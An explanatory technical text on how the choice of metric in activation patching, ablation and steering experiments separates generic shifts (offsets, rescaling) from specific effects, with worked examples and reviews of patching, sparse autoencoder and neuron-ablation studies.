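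In research on belief bias, this led to a substantive mistake. People in these studies judge whether a conclusion follows logically, and they say "valid" more often when the conclusion is believable. In typical figures from Rotello and Heit (2014), *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, people accepted 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, a gap of 25 points. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 68% and 32%, a gap of 36 points. For decades, researchers took the larger gap as evidence that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* recounts how Dube and colleagues then collected confidence ratings and drew ROC curves. The believable and unbelievable problems lay on a single curve, so believability had changed how readily people said "valid" but not their ability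 to spot valid arguments.

The method assumes that the targets and the controls would have changed by the same amount without the specific effect, which economists call parallel trends. An answer offset satisfies this assumption on margins but violates it on probabilities. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows when the assumption holds on every scale that preserves the order of the outcomes. If the outcomes follow normal distributions, it does so only if the two groups would have had the same distribution as each other both before and after the intervention, or if neither group's distribution would have changed, in which case there was no generic shift to remove.

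A practical rule for choosing controls is therefore to match their starting margins to those of the targets. If the control X-rays also averaged −1 with the same spread, the offset would raise both groups' probabilities by the same amount, and the difference in differences would be zero on any scale. Doubling the margins would move both averages to −2, so its effect would also cancel. The rule still assumes that the generic shift affects matched items equally, which matching their starting margins can't guarantee.

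Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test for dependence on scale. The researcher adds the change in the controls' distribution to the targets' original distribution and checks whether the result is a possible distribution. The result is impossible under the answer offset in the X-ray example. At a margin of −3, the pneumonia X-rays start with a density of 0.05, while the density of the healthy ones falls from 0.40 to 0.05. The implied density for the pneumonia X-rays is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.40, or about −0.3. A density can't be negative, so the answer depends on the scale. Even if a data set passes the test, the answer may still depend on the scale.

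### Cross-entropy loss

Cross-entropy loss uses the probability of the right answer on every item, so it includes the healthy X-rays. At the mean margins, the loss is 1.31 on a pneumonia X-ray and 0.05 on a healthy one, an average of 0.68. The offset brings both losses to 0.31, which lowers the average because the loss on pneumonia X-rays falls by much more than the loss on healthy ones rises. The specific effect lowers the average further, to 0.18. Averaging over the full spread of each group would give slightly higher losses and the same pattern.

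An offset can therefore reduce the loss substantially when the model starts out biased. A rise in both answers can also do this. In the version of the example where half the probability starts elsewhere, it lowers the average loss from 1.37 to 0.81. This reduction of 0.57 is larger than the 0.50 from the specific effect, even though the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" has not changed on any X-ray. Rescaling can raise or lower the loss. Doubling the original margins raises it to 1.06 because the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. If the average margins had been +1 and −1, doubling them would have lowered the loss from 0.31 to 0.13.

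Loss is still useful for measuring whether the probabilities, as they stand, have become better predictions, and correcting a bias is a real improvement by that standard. Loss also shows when steering has made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which a yes-or-no margin would miss.

A researcher can make loss more specific by recalibrating first. Separately before and after the intervention, they find the constant and positive scale factor that minimise the loss when applied to all the margins, then compare the two minimum losses. The fitted constant and factor absorb any offset or rescaling, so neither changes the minimum loss. Fitting the constant alone doesn't remove the effect of rescaling. In the example, the minimum loss is then 0.31 for the original margins, with a constant of 2, and 0.13 after the doubling, with a constant of 4, which is the same as the minimum after the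 specific effect. The researcher should also fit the constant and factor on different items from those used to measure the loss, so that chance patterns don't count as improvement.

### KL divergence

At the mean margins, the KL divergence from the unmodified run averages 0.32 for the offset and 0.23 for the specific effect. The offset scores higher because it changes both groups of X-rays. The rise in both answers scores 0.43 and rescaling scores 0.09, so anyone using KL divergence to find the most important of the four interventions would rank the specific effect third.

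In patching, researchers usually measure the divergence from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda define the effect as the reduction that the patch achieves:

KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched)

This version measures whether the output moves closer to the clean run's output, but a generic shift towards the clean run's answer also reduces the divergence.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of vectors that make models refuse requests, uses a version with two reference runs:

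directional KL = KL(corrupted, patched) − KL(clean, patched)

Directional KL is high when the patched output is closer to the clean run than to the corrupted one. In that study, it gave nearly the same results as the margin, which the paper kept as its main metric. The two metrics are similar because the terms in directional KL that depend on the patched run combine into one sum, which weights each token's patched log-probability by its clean probability minus its corrupted probability. These weights add up to zero, so directional KL is a margin over the whole vocabulary. With only two possible answers, it is exactly proportional to the ordinary margin, apart from an additive constant. The agreement confirms that the margin had not missed important effects on other tokens, but it does not rule out an answer offset, which changes both metrics alike.

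KL divergence is useful for checking that nothing changed, because it covers every token. A small divergence on the control questions is therefore stronger evidence than an unchanged answer that an intervention did not affect them. KL divergence also suits tests of whether a proposed circuit (a small set of components) reproduces the full model. Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can have a larger margin than the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence penalises such a circuit for any departure from the full model's output, though it also responds to variation that the researcher may not care about.

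### Accuracy

The original model catches 16% of the pneumonia X-rays and clears 99.9% of the healthy ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Under the offset, the model catches 84% and clears 84%, which raises balanced accuracy to 0.84. The specific effect raises it to 0.92. The offset raises the score by 26 points even though half the X-rays in the set are healthy.

Accuracy rises because the original model's threshold of 0 is well above the best threshold for this set, which is −2, halfway between the two averages. The offset raises both averages so that their midpoint is 0. A second offset of 2 would move the averages to +3 and +1 and bring balanced accuracy back to 0.58. The same intervention can therefore raise accuracy on one model or test and lower it on another.

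Dong and colleagues observed this pattern after training models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which made the models more ready to act. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points on tests where a model had started out too cautious, but usually fell or stayed within its error where a model had started out too ready to act. The AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value throughout.

Rescaling does not affect accuracy, since it never changes the sign of a margin. Raising "Yes" and "No" equally does not affect it either if the researcher compares only those two answers. But if the correct answer has to be the model's most likely token out of the whole vocabulary, raising both answers above "The" can turn a failure into a success.

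Accuracy also scores each item only as right or wrong. An intervention that moves a margin from −2.5 to −0.5 leaves the item's score unchanged, while one that moves it from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the score from wrong to right. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this matters most in exploratory patching. Many components may each contribute a little, but only the one that happens to push the answer over the threshold appears to matter.

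Splitting the items can make the confusion complete. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards "Yes" in some runs and towards "No" in others, then compares accuracy when the steering favours the right answer with accuracy when it favours the wrong one. Rotello and Heit analysed the equivalent comparison in belief-bias studies, where neuroscientists separated problems on which belief and logic agree from those on which they conflict. With equal numbers of valid and invalid problems, the algebra reduces to

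accuracy when they agree − accuracy when they conflict = "valid" rate for believable problems − "valid" rate for unbelievable problems

The right side contains only response rates, even though the left side looks like a measure of reasoning. For the figures above, accuracy is 77% when belief and logic agree and 54% when they conflict, and the "valid" rates are 73.5% and 50%. Rotello and Heit found the same pattern with abstract problems, where belief could play no part. One group was told that 85% of the arguments were valid and another that 15% were, but both got the same set, half of it valid. Treating the first group's problems as "believable" gave accuracies of 74% and 44%. In the steering version, any vector that makes "Yes" more common would produce such a gap, even if it had nothing to do with the content.

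With multiple-choice questions, moving the right answer through every position limits how much a model can gain from preferring one letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked each question four times, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn, and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the same letter scores 25%. As in the X-ray example, though, an offset that counteracts an existing preference will still raise the average.

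### d' and AUC

The offset leaves d' at 2. Rescaling doubles the distance between the averages, from 2 to 4, but also doubles the standard deviation, so d' stays at 2. The specific effect moves only the pneumonia average, which increases the distance to 4 and leaves the standard deviation at 1, so d' rises to 4. The AUC, calculated from the margins, is 0.92 before the intervention and after each of the generic shifts, and 0.998 after the specific effect.

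These results assume that the researcher calculates d' from the margins. Calculating it from answers is riskier because the false-alarm rate starts at about one in a thousand. With 100 X-rays in each group, the researcher would probably see 16 hits and no false alarms before the offset, and 84 hits and 16 false alarms after it. With the log-linear correction, d' appears to rise from 1.60 to 1.96, but only because the correction lowers the first estimate.

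When d' is 4, the AUC is almost at its maximum of 1. Another specific effect of 2 would raise d' to 6 but increase the AUC by only about 0.002.

Neither measure identifies the kind of generic shift. A vector that made the model detect signs of pneumonia in every X-ray would raise the margins of both groups, just as a preference for the word "Yes" would, and d' would stay at 2 in both cases. The two shifts would differ on questions about something else, such as whether the patient has a broken rib, because the preference for "Yes" would affect those answers too.

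### Swapping the prompts in a patching experiment

Patching experiments often have no separate control items, but they do have two prompts that can exchange roles. Take a model with a margin of +3 for "Paris" over "Rome" on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −3 on the Colosseum prompt. The researcher patches an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run. Suppose the patch carries no information about the landmark and simply adds 1.5 in favour of "Paris", perhaps because the disturbed model falls back on the more common city. The patched margin is −1.5, and the recovery is

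(−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 25%

The researcher then swaps the prompts, so that the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the right answer is "Rome". The margin of "Rome" over "Paris" is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The patch still adds 1.5 in favour of "Paris", so the patched margin is −4.5 and the recovery is −25%. The average recovery over the two orders is zero. An activation that encoded the landmark would favour "Paris" in the first experiment and "Rome" in the second, so its recovery would be positive both times.

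The swap requires a corrupted prompt with its own correct answer. Zhang and Nanda's preferred method creates such a prompt by replacing the landmark with a similar one. Adding random noise to the prompt doesn't work because a noisy prompt has no natural second answer.

The generic shift cancels exactly only in the margin. The table below puts the other metrics on the same scale, where the corrupted run is 0% and the clean run is 100%, and counts only the two city names.

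| Metric | Original order | Swapped order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 25% | −25% | 0% |
| Probability of the right answer | 15% | −4% | 5% |
| Reduction in KL divergence from the clean run | 47% | −51% | −2% |

With probability as the metric, a false recovery of 5% remains because the probability curve is flatter below the corrupted margin than above it. A researcher scanning hundreds of attention heads for small effects could easily mistake that 5% for a finding.

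Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts and averaging the results does not remove the effect of general damage to the model on any metric. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that only makes the model less certain will lower that probability and improve the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that halves the margin moves it from −3 to −1.5 in both orders, so the recovery is 25% each time and the average is also 25%. A patch that erased the model's preference altogether would give 50%.

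When the clean and corrupted margins are equal and opposite, moving the model towards indifference can't produce a recovery above 50%, because a higher recovery requires the margin to change sign. For smaller recoveries, it helps to check the log-probability of each answer separately. If the wrong answer loses probability and the right one gains little, damage is the more likely explanation.

Dong and colleagues' reversed questions rely on the same arithmetic to separate caution from a preference for "No". If the true threshold is τ and the preference is b, the two wordings give measured thresholds of τ + b and τ − b. Half their sum is τ, and half their difference is b. In the four models whose caution came from a preference for "No", b was between 3 and 4 on a scale where the evidence ran only from −3 to 3.

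### The metrics side by side

The table shows the change each intervention causes in the X-ray example. The probabilities, losses and KL divergences are calculated at the mean margins. All changes in the margin come from the "Yes" logit. Accuracy, d' and AUC compare only "Yes" and "No".

| Metric | Answer offset of 2 | Rescaling by 2 | Rise of 2 in both answers | Specific effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
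| Logit of "Yes", pneumonia X-rays | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Margin, pneumonia X-rays | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Probability of "Yes", pneumonia X-rays | +0.46 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.46 |
| Difference in differences, margins | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Difference in differences, probabilities | +0.24 | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.46 |
| Mean cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | −0.37 | +0.38 | −0.57 | −0.50 |
| Mean KL divergence from the unmodified run | +0.32 | +0.09 | +0.43 | +0.23 |
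| Balanced accuracy | +0.26 | 0 | 0 | +0.34 |
| d' | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| AUC | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |

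## How much do patching and ablation results depend on the metric?

By 2023 activation patching was a standard method, but researchers corrupted their prompts in different ways and measured the effects with different metrics. Kevin Meng's team studied factual recall by adding random noise to the prompt and measuring the probability of the right answer. Kevin Wang's team studied a grammatical task by swapping names and measuring the margin. Zhang and Nanda reran both experiments with several combinations of corruption and metric to see whether the conclusions would change.

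### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng's team proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact mainly while processing the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of prompts. They patched the MLP layers, which process each token separately, in groups of five at every token position. They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided this sum by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

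| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under margin |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Add random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Replacing the subject gives strong evidence that the last token is special when the effect is measured by probability, but very little when it is measured by the margin. With noise, which tokens appear to matter more depends on the metric.

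The shape of the probability curve could produce this pattern. Suppose the corrupted margin is −3, and one patch raises it by 1 and another by 3. The second patch's effect is three times as large when measured by the margin, but 6.3 times as large when measured by the probability of the right answer, because the curve gets steeper as the margin approaches zero. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this makes plots of patching effects look too sharp.

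Corrupting the input with noise made the peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacing the subject did, whichever metric Zhang and Nanda used.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In the grammatical task, a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang's team had identified a circuit of attention heads that perform this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass on a signal to avoid the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" make the right name less likely.

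Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise, and patched one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Margin | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
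| Name swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Name swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Margin | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With the name swap, the choice of metric changed the result for only one head, 11.10. With noise, it changed the result for four.

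Probability missed head 11.10 because a probability can't fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The cut-off for detection was −0.027, and the head scored −0.022. When noise was used for the corruption, the right name started at 0.13, which left enough room to detect both negative heads. Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which lowered the starting probability to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative head, but the margin still detected both.

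The results depended more on which word the researchers corrupted than on the metric. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, the margin detected all three name movers and both negative heads, but none of the heads that signal which name to avoid. Probability detected one name mover. KL divergence detected all three name movers but neither negative head, so it doesn't reliably detect harmful components either.

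### What the noise disrupted

Noise did more than remove the information about which name was repeated. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a name swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, which was now the right one. After noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

Zhang and Nanda also restored the clean activations of the heads that signal which name to avoid. This recovered the whole margin after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise, probably because the noise had also damaged other inputs to the name movers.

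Noise may also explain why head 0.10 had the wrong sign under two metrics. This head normally helps by linking the second "John" to the first, but it is in the first layer and reads the noisy token directly, so this behaviour largely disappeared.

### Checks on other tasks

Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on two more tasks. In one, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the next argument. When they replaced a word in the prompt, they detected seven combinations of head and position with the margin, three with KL divergence and two with probability. With all three metrics, they detected the two heads that an earlier study had found to copy the argument's name. In the other task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one. They detected five helpful heads with the margin, four with KL divergence and three with probability,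 including the same three heads each time. The choice of metric therefore seems to have fairly little effect on whether the strongest components are detected, but it does affect how many components are detected in total.

A metric from an earlier study of arithmetic caused a more serious distortion. It averages two relative changes, the rise in the right answer's probability and the fall in the wrong one's:

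½ × [(patched P(right) − corrupted P(right)) / corrupted P(right) + (corrupted P(wrong) − patched P(wrong)) / patched P(wrong)]

Replacing the numbers in a sum usually leaves the right answer with a tiny probability, and dividing by this corrupted probability inflates the first term. A rise from 0.001 to 0.011 contributes 10 to that term, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 contributes 1. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak that the earlier study reported and traced it to this division.

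### Advice from 2024

Heimersheim and Nanda show that the layer where an effect appears can depend on the metric. They patched successive layers of GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, while its probability jumped around layer 17. Its log-probability stopped rising meaningfully after layer 17, although the margin showed that the model was still becoming more confident. A researcher using only one of these metrics could easily mistake the layer where it jumps for the layer where the model retrieves the fact.

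They advise calculating several metrics for every patch, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and looking into any disagreement between them. They expect the choice of metric to matter most when researchers are searching for components, and less when researchers are testing a finished circuit and expect a clear yes or no.

They prefer the margin partly because each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a component can easily add 1 to a margin but can't easily multiply it by 1.5 or raise a probability by 0.2. But of the five kinds of metric they compare, the margin is the only one they list as definitely open to a false positive when a patch simply breaks the model.

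### A large effect that flips few answers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied the same name task in GPT-2 small. They patched single directions within an activation, trying to change only the information about which name came first. A successful patch should make the model choose the repeated name. They measured success with the fractional logit difference decrease:

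FLDD = 1 − patched margin / clean margin

An FLDD of 0% means that the patch did not change the logit difference between the two names, 100% means that the model gives both names equal logits, and anything higher means that it gives the wrong name the higher logit. The paper also reports interchange accuracy, the share of patches that succeed in making the model predict the wrong name.

| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
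|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction in the MLP layer appears to have almost no effect when measured by accuracy, but a large one when measured by fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because a component that removes half the logit difference won't flip many answers alone, but three such components together would.

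Rescaling could also produce the 47% FLDD, since multiplying every margin by 0.53 would do so without flipping any answers. But the 140.7% requires the margins to change sign, which rescaling could not do.

Makelov and colleagues also found that, after the patch, the MLP layer's output pushed the name movers' attention towards the wrong position, which is further evidence that patching the direction did more than weaken the model. But patching the whole layer had almost no effect, so the direction was still misleading about how the model normally works.

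They explain this with a toy network that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose x is 1 and we patch in the hidden state for 5 along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The patch has created a new pathway through the second value, which the network never uses, and left the real pathway, the third value, unchanged. Yet from the output alone, it looks as if the patch has found where the network stores x.

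No output metric can reveal this, because the output is exactly what a successful patch should give. Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part of each direction that can't affect later layers. The MLP direction's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, while the residual-stream direction's effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds a related problem in directions trained to maximise an effect. Replacing the whole state while keeping the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect. Trained directions, by contrast, produced much of their additional effect by changing attention at the position where the model answers. To make a very small attention weight α large, a patch must raise the underlying score by about ln(1/α), or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. A trained direction can raise the score that much even when swapping in a real activation does not.

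### Adding up effects in log-odds

In their study of how Llama 2 suppresses a forbidden answer, Wang and colleagues cared about the metric because they wanted to rank 1,057 components by their contribution to the suppression. Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, or about 7 in natural log-odds. Just 35 components were enough to produce the full effect.

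If those 35 contributed equally, each would lower the log-odds by about 0.2. Because probabilities saturate near 100%, that would lower a probability of 99% only to 98.8%, a change that is easy to overlook.

Log-odds also have a natural interpretation as evidence, because the contributions of independent pieces of evidence to the log-odds add up. Wang and colleagues tested how well patching effects add up in this way by comparing the sum of the individual patches' effects with the effect of making all the patches together. Even on log-odds, the best scale, the sum was smaller than the joint effect, though the gap was narrower for small sets of components and in the larger models.

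### Scores for circuits

Once researchers have proposed a circuit, they usually test it by ablating everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common definition of faithfulness, where m is any metric, such as the margin:

faithfulness = (mean m of the circuit − mean m with everything ablated) / (mean m of the full model − mean m with everything ablated)

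A perfect circuit scores 1. It should also contain everything important, so ablating only the circuit should be about as harmful as ablating the whole model.

The score can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that hurt the right answer. It can also be negative, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that uses the margin by default, keeps negative values because the sign is informative. A circuit can score 1 without behaving like the model, because the formula averages over questions. If the full model has a margin of 3 on every question, a circuit with a margin of 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest has the same average.

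The type of ablation can change the score as much as the metric does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of this. Miller and colleagues (2024) concluded that faithfulness scores reflect researchers' ablation choices as much as the circuit itself. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that each combination of corruption and metric recovered a different part of the name circuit in GPT-2 small, and that none recovered all of it.

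*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. The paper ran each automated search method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run, and compared circuits of the same size found by the same method. Faithfulness was sometimes higher for the worse circuit, even when the search had already found a better one. Which circuit scored best also depended on whether the test replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros, averages or values from other prompts.

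Metrics sometimes agree closely. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure of similarity between internal vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and found that both picked out almost the same attention heads and neurons on the task it examined. Like the agreement between directional KL and the margin, this agreement does not rule out a generic shift.

### Scores for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation as a combination of a few learned features. To check how much the rewriting loses, researchers put the reconstructed activation back into the model and measure its predictions. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for these autoencoders, defines the loss-recovered score as

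(loss with reconstruction − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

Replacing an activation with zeros can do so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2. The reconstruction scores 98% because it avoids 8.8 of the 9 points of loss that zeroing adds, yet the typical probability of the correct next token has still fallen by 18% from the original. In tests reported in *C²R* (2026), all but one type of autoencoder reached full recovery, so the score could not distinguish among the types that did.

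A KL score avoids part of the problem. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives it as

1 − KL(original, reconstruction) / KL(original, zeros)

The KL score still uses zeros as the baseline, but gains on some tokens can't cancel losses on others. For example, suppose a model has only two possible tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the reconstruction changes the correct token's probability to 0.6 in one place and 0.417 in another, the average loss stays the same and the loss-recovered score is 1. The KL divergence is above zero in both places, so the KL score falls below 1.

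Neither score measures whether the features are meaningful. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short round of training that directly penalised KL divergence. This training closed 20 to 50% of the remaining gap in loss, but other tests of the features gave mixed results. Several corrections, including a simple linear adapter, brought similar gains, and their gains did not add up when combined. Karvonen suggests that they all fixed the same simple error. Much of the improvement in loss could therefore come from a general correction rather than from better features.

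### Neurons that shift a diagnosis

Most of these comparisons are about which components a metric detects. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether the components it found affected a model's sensitivity or its response bias.

Eight audio-language models were tested on recordings of older adults describing a picture of a kitchen. Depending on the condition, a model received the speech, a transcript or both, and one version of the transcript also marked pauses and hesitations. The model had to choose between "The speaker is cognitively healthy" and "The speaker is cognitively impaired", labelled A and B.

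Every question appeared twice, with the options in opposite orders. Averaging the log-odds of "impaired" over both orders removes a constant preference for one letter but not a preference for one diagnosis. The study could measure the second kind of bias.

The researchers looked for neurons that were active more often for one group of speakers than for the other. They used 15 recordings from each group that the model had classified correctly and with some confidence. For each diagnosis, they selected the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference towards that group and set their activations to zero. If the "healthy" neurons support the answer "healthy", ablating them should push the model towards "impaired".

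Five models performed well enough to include, which gave 24 sets of neurons across the types of input. For each set, Zhao and colleagues also ablated 20 random sets matched to it in the number of neurons per layer. They required a significant difference in both the probability and the log-odds, so that a result could not depend on only one metric. Seven of the 24 sets passed.

Four of these had especially large effects, shifting the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6 on average, compared with at most 0.17 for the random sets. In Kimi-Audio, ablating the "healthy" neurons changed the answer for 88% of the healthy speakers whom the model had judged correctly, while ablating the random sets changed it for 16%.

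Random neurons may be a weak comparison because many of them are rarely active, so Zhao and colleagues also used sets matched for activity. All four main sets still passed, although the matched sets had much more variable effects. For one weaker set in another model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, the matched neurons shifted the log-odds by 1.60 on average, about twice as far as the selected neurons and in the opposite direction, so neurons that were not selected for their connection with the diagnosis can also cause large shifts.

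### How much of the change was an offset?

To find out what kind of change the ablation had caused, Zhao and colleagues calculated the change in log-odds, d, for each recording and then the offset share:

offset share = (mean of d)² / mean of d²

The mean of d² equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The share is therefore 1 if every recording moves by the same amount, and 0 if the movements average to zero. For changes of 1, 2 and 3, the squared mean is 4 and the mean square is 4.67, so the share is 4/4.67, or 0.86.

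The table shows the four main sets. The spread is the standard deviation of the shifts, calculated from the mean shift and the offset share. The rank correlation compares the order of the recordings before and after the ablation, where 1 means the order did not change.

| Model and input | Ablated neurons | Mean shift towards "impaired" | Spread | Offset share | Rank correlation | Change in AUC |
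|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | Healthy | +1.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.925 | −0.059 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech | Impaired | −2.51 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.953 | −0.040 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech and transcript | Impaired | −2.63 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.964 | +0.001 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | Healthy | +1.77 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.935 | 0.000 |

These neurons appear to matter a great deal when the effect of removing them is measured by the probability, the log-odds or the number of changed answers. Removing them barely changes the AUC, however, so the models still tell impaired speakers from healthy ones almost as well as before. The ablation mainly moved the threshold. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from every recording's log-odds, 90 to 97% of the decisions matched those of the original model.

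The random sets show that the selected neurons have unusual influence over the decision, but those neurons could still have the same effect on every recording.

A high offset share does not prove an offset either. Suppose an ablation lowered the log-odds by the same amount for all 67 impaired speakers in the test set and did nothing to the 40 healthy ones. The effect would be perfectly specific, yet its offset share would be 67/107, or 0.63, slightly more than Qwen3-Omni's. Such an effect would normally lower the AUC, and Qwen3-Omni's AUC did not change, which helps to rule out this explanation.

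Rescaling can also produce a high share if most of the log-odds have the same sign. But in Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, about half the recordings started on each side of zero, so rescaling would have moved the two halves in opposite directions. In MiniCPM, about three quarters started on the "impaired" side, so the direction of the shifts is less informative there. However, rescaling can't change answers, and the two ablations reversed 38% and 55% of MiniCPM's correct "impaired" judgements.

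### What the reordering means

A pure offset would leave the recordings in the same order. All four ablations changed the order somewhat, each more than any of its 20 random sets did. The ablations also compressed the range of the log-odds. The full effect was therefore a large offset with some rescaling and some change specific to individual recordings.

Reordering speakers can leave the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on comparisons between a healthy speaker and an impaired one, which make up 47% of the possible pairs in the test set. If two impaired speakers swap places, the rank correlation falls but the AUC stays the same. Swaps between the groups can also cancel out. In Qwen3-Omni, the shifts varied considerably between recordings, but this did not make the model better or worse at separating the groups.

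Zhao and colleagues could not identify what the variation depended on. It was not systematically related to recording length, speaking speed, the number of pauses or fillers, or how much of the picture the speaker described.

Sensitivity may also have fallen slightly in two cases, where the AUC dropped by 0.059 and 0.040, more than under the random ablations. The researchers resampled the recordings to test whether each drop differed from zero, and neither result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 107 recordings, the study can't exclude a modest loss.

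### A bias towards a diagnosis

The offset was general across speakers but did not extend to every question. Zhao and colleagues ablated the same neurons while asking whether the speaker was male or female. In Kimi-Audio, the set that had shifted the diagnosis by 1.60 moved the log-odds for gender by only 0.23, about as much as random neurons did. However, one of the main sets in MiniCPM moved the log-odds for gender by 1.35, compared with 0.57 for random neurons. No answers changed, but that is weak evidence of specificity because the models were almost certain about gender.

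Neurons selected using speech alone also shifted decisions based only on transcripts, and three of the four main sets of neurons had a similar effect on a second collection of recordings. This is consistent with a bias that acts on the decision regardless of the form of the evidence.

The bias arose mostly before the final position of the prompt. In the two models that allowed this test, ablating the neurons everywhere except the final position reproduced nearly the whole shift, while ablating them only at the final position had little effect. The strongest effects came from ablating them at the question and answer options that followed the recording. An intervention can therefore act well before the output and still produce something close to an offset.

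Far more neurons carried information about the diagnosis than controlled the decision. Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activity of the selected neurons and obtained AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. Classifiers trained on random sets of neurons of the same size did about as well.

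## When steering raises a test score, has the model become better at the task?

In the studies that have checked, the model had usually not become better at the task when steering raised its score. Steering can raise a score by moving a badly placed threshold, which leaves the model no better at telling the two kinds of case apart. Three 2026 studies, by Farina and colleagues, by Zhou, and by Dong and colleagues, tried to separate this effect from real improvement, using chest X-rays, earthquake damage and the decision to use a tool. Most of the gains came from moving the threshold, though the result for one of the X-ray models is harder to explain.

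### Chest X-rays and threshold calibration

Farina and colleagues tested MedGemma, NV-Reason and CheXOne, three models that read X-rays and answer questions about them. The test set had 624 children's chest X-rays, 390 of them with pneumonia. They turned the logits of "Yes" and "No" into a score between 0 and 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as "Yes".

The experiment used three steering vectors. The text vector was the difference between 30 statements affirming pneumonia and 30 denying it. The image vector was the difference between 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 healthy ones, all paired with the same question. The yes/no vector contrasted 30 affirmative prompts with 30 negative ones, to control for a general tendency to agree.

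The main metric was F1, which ignores correct "No" answers:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

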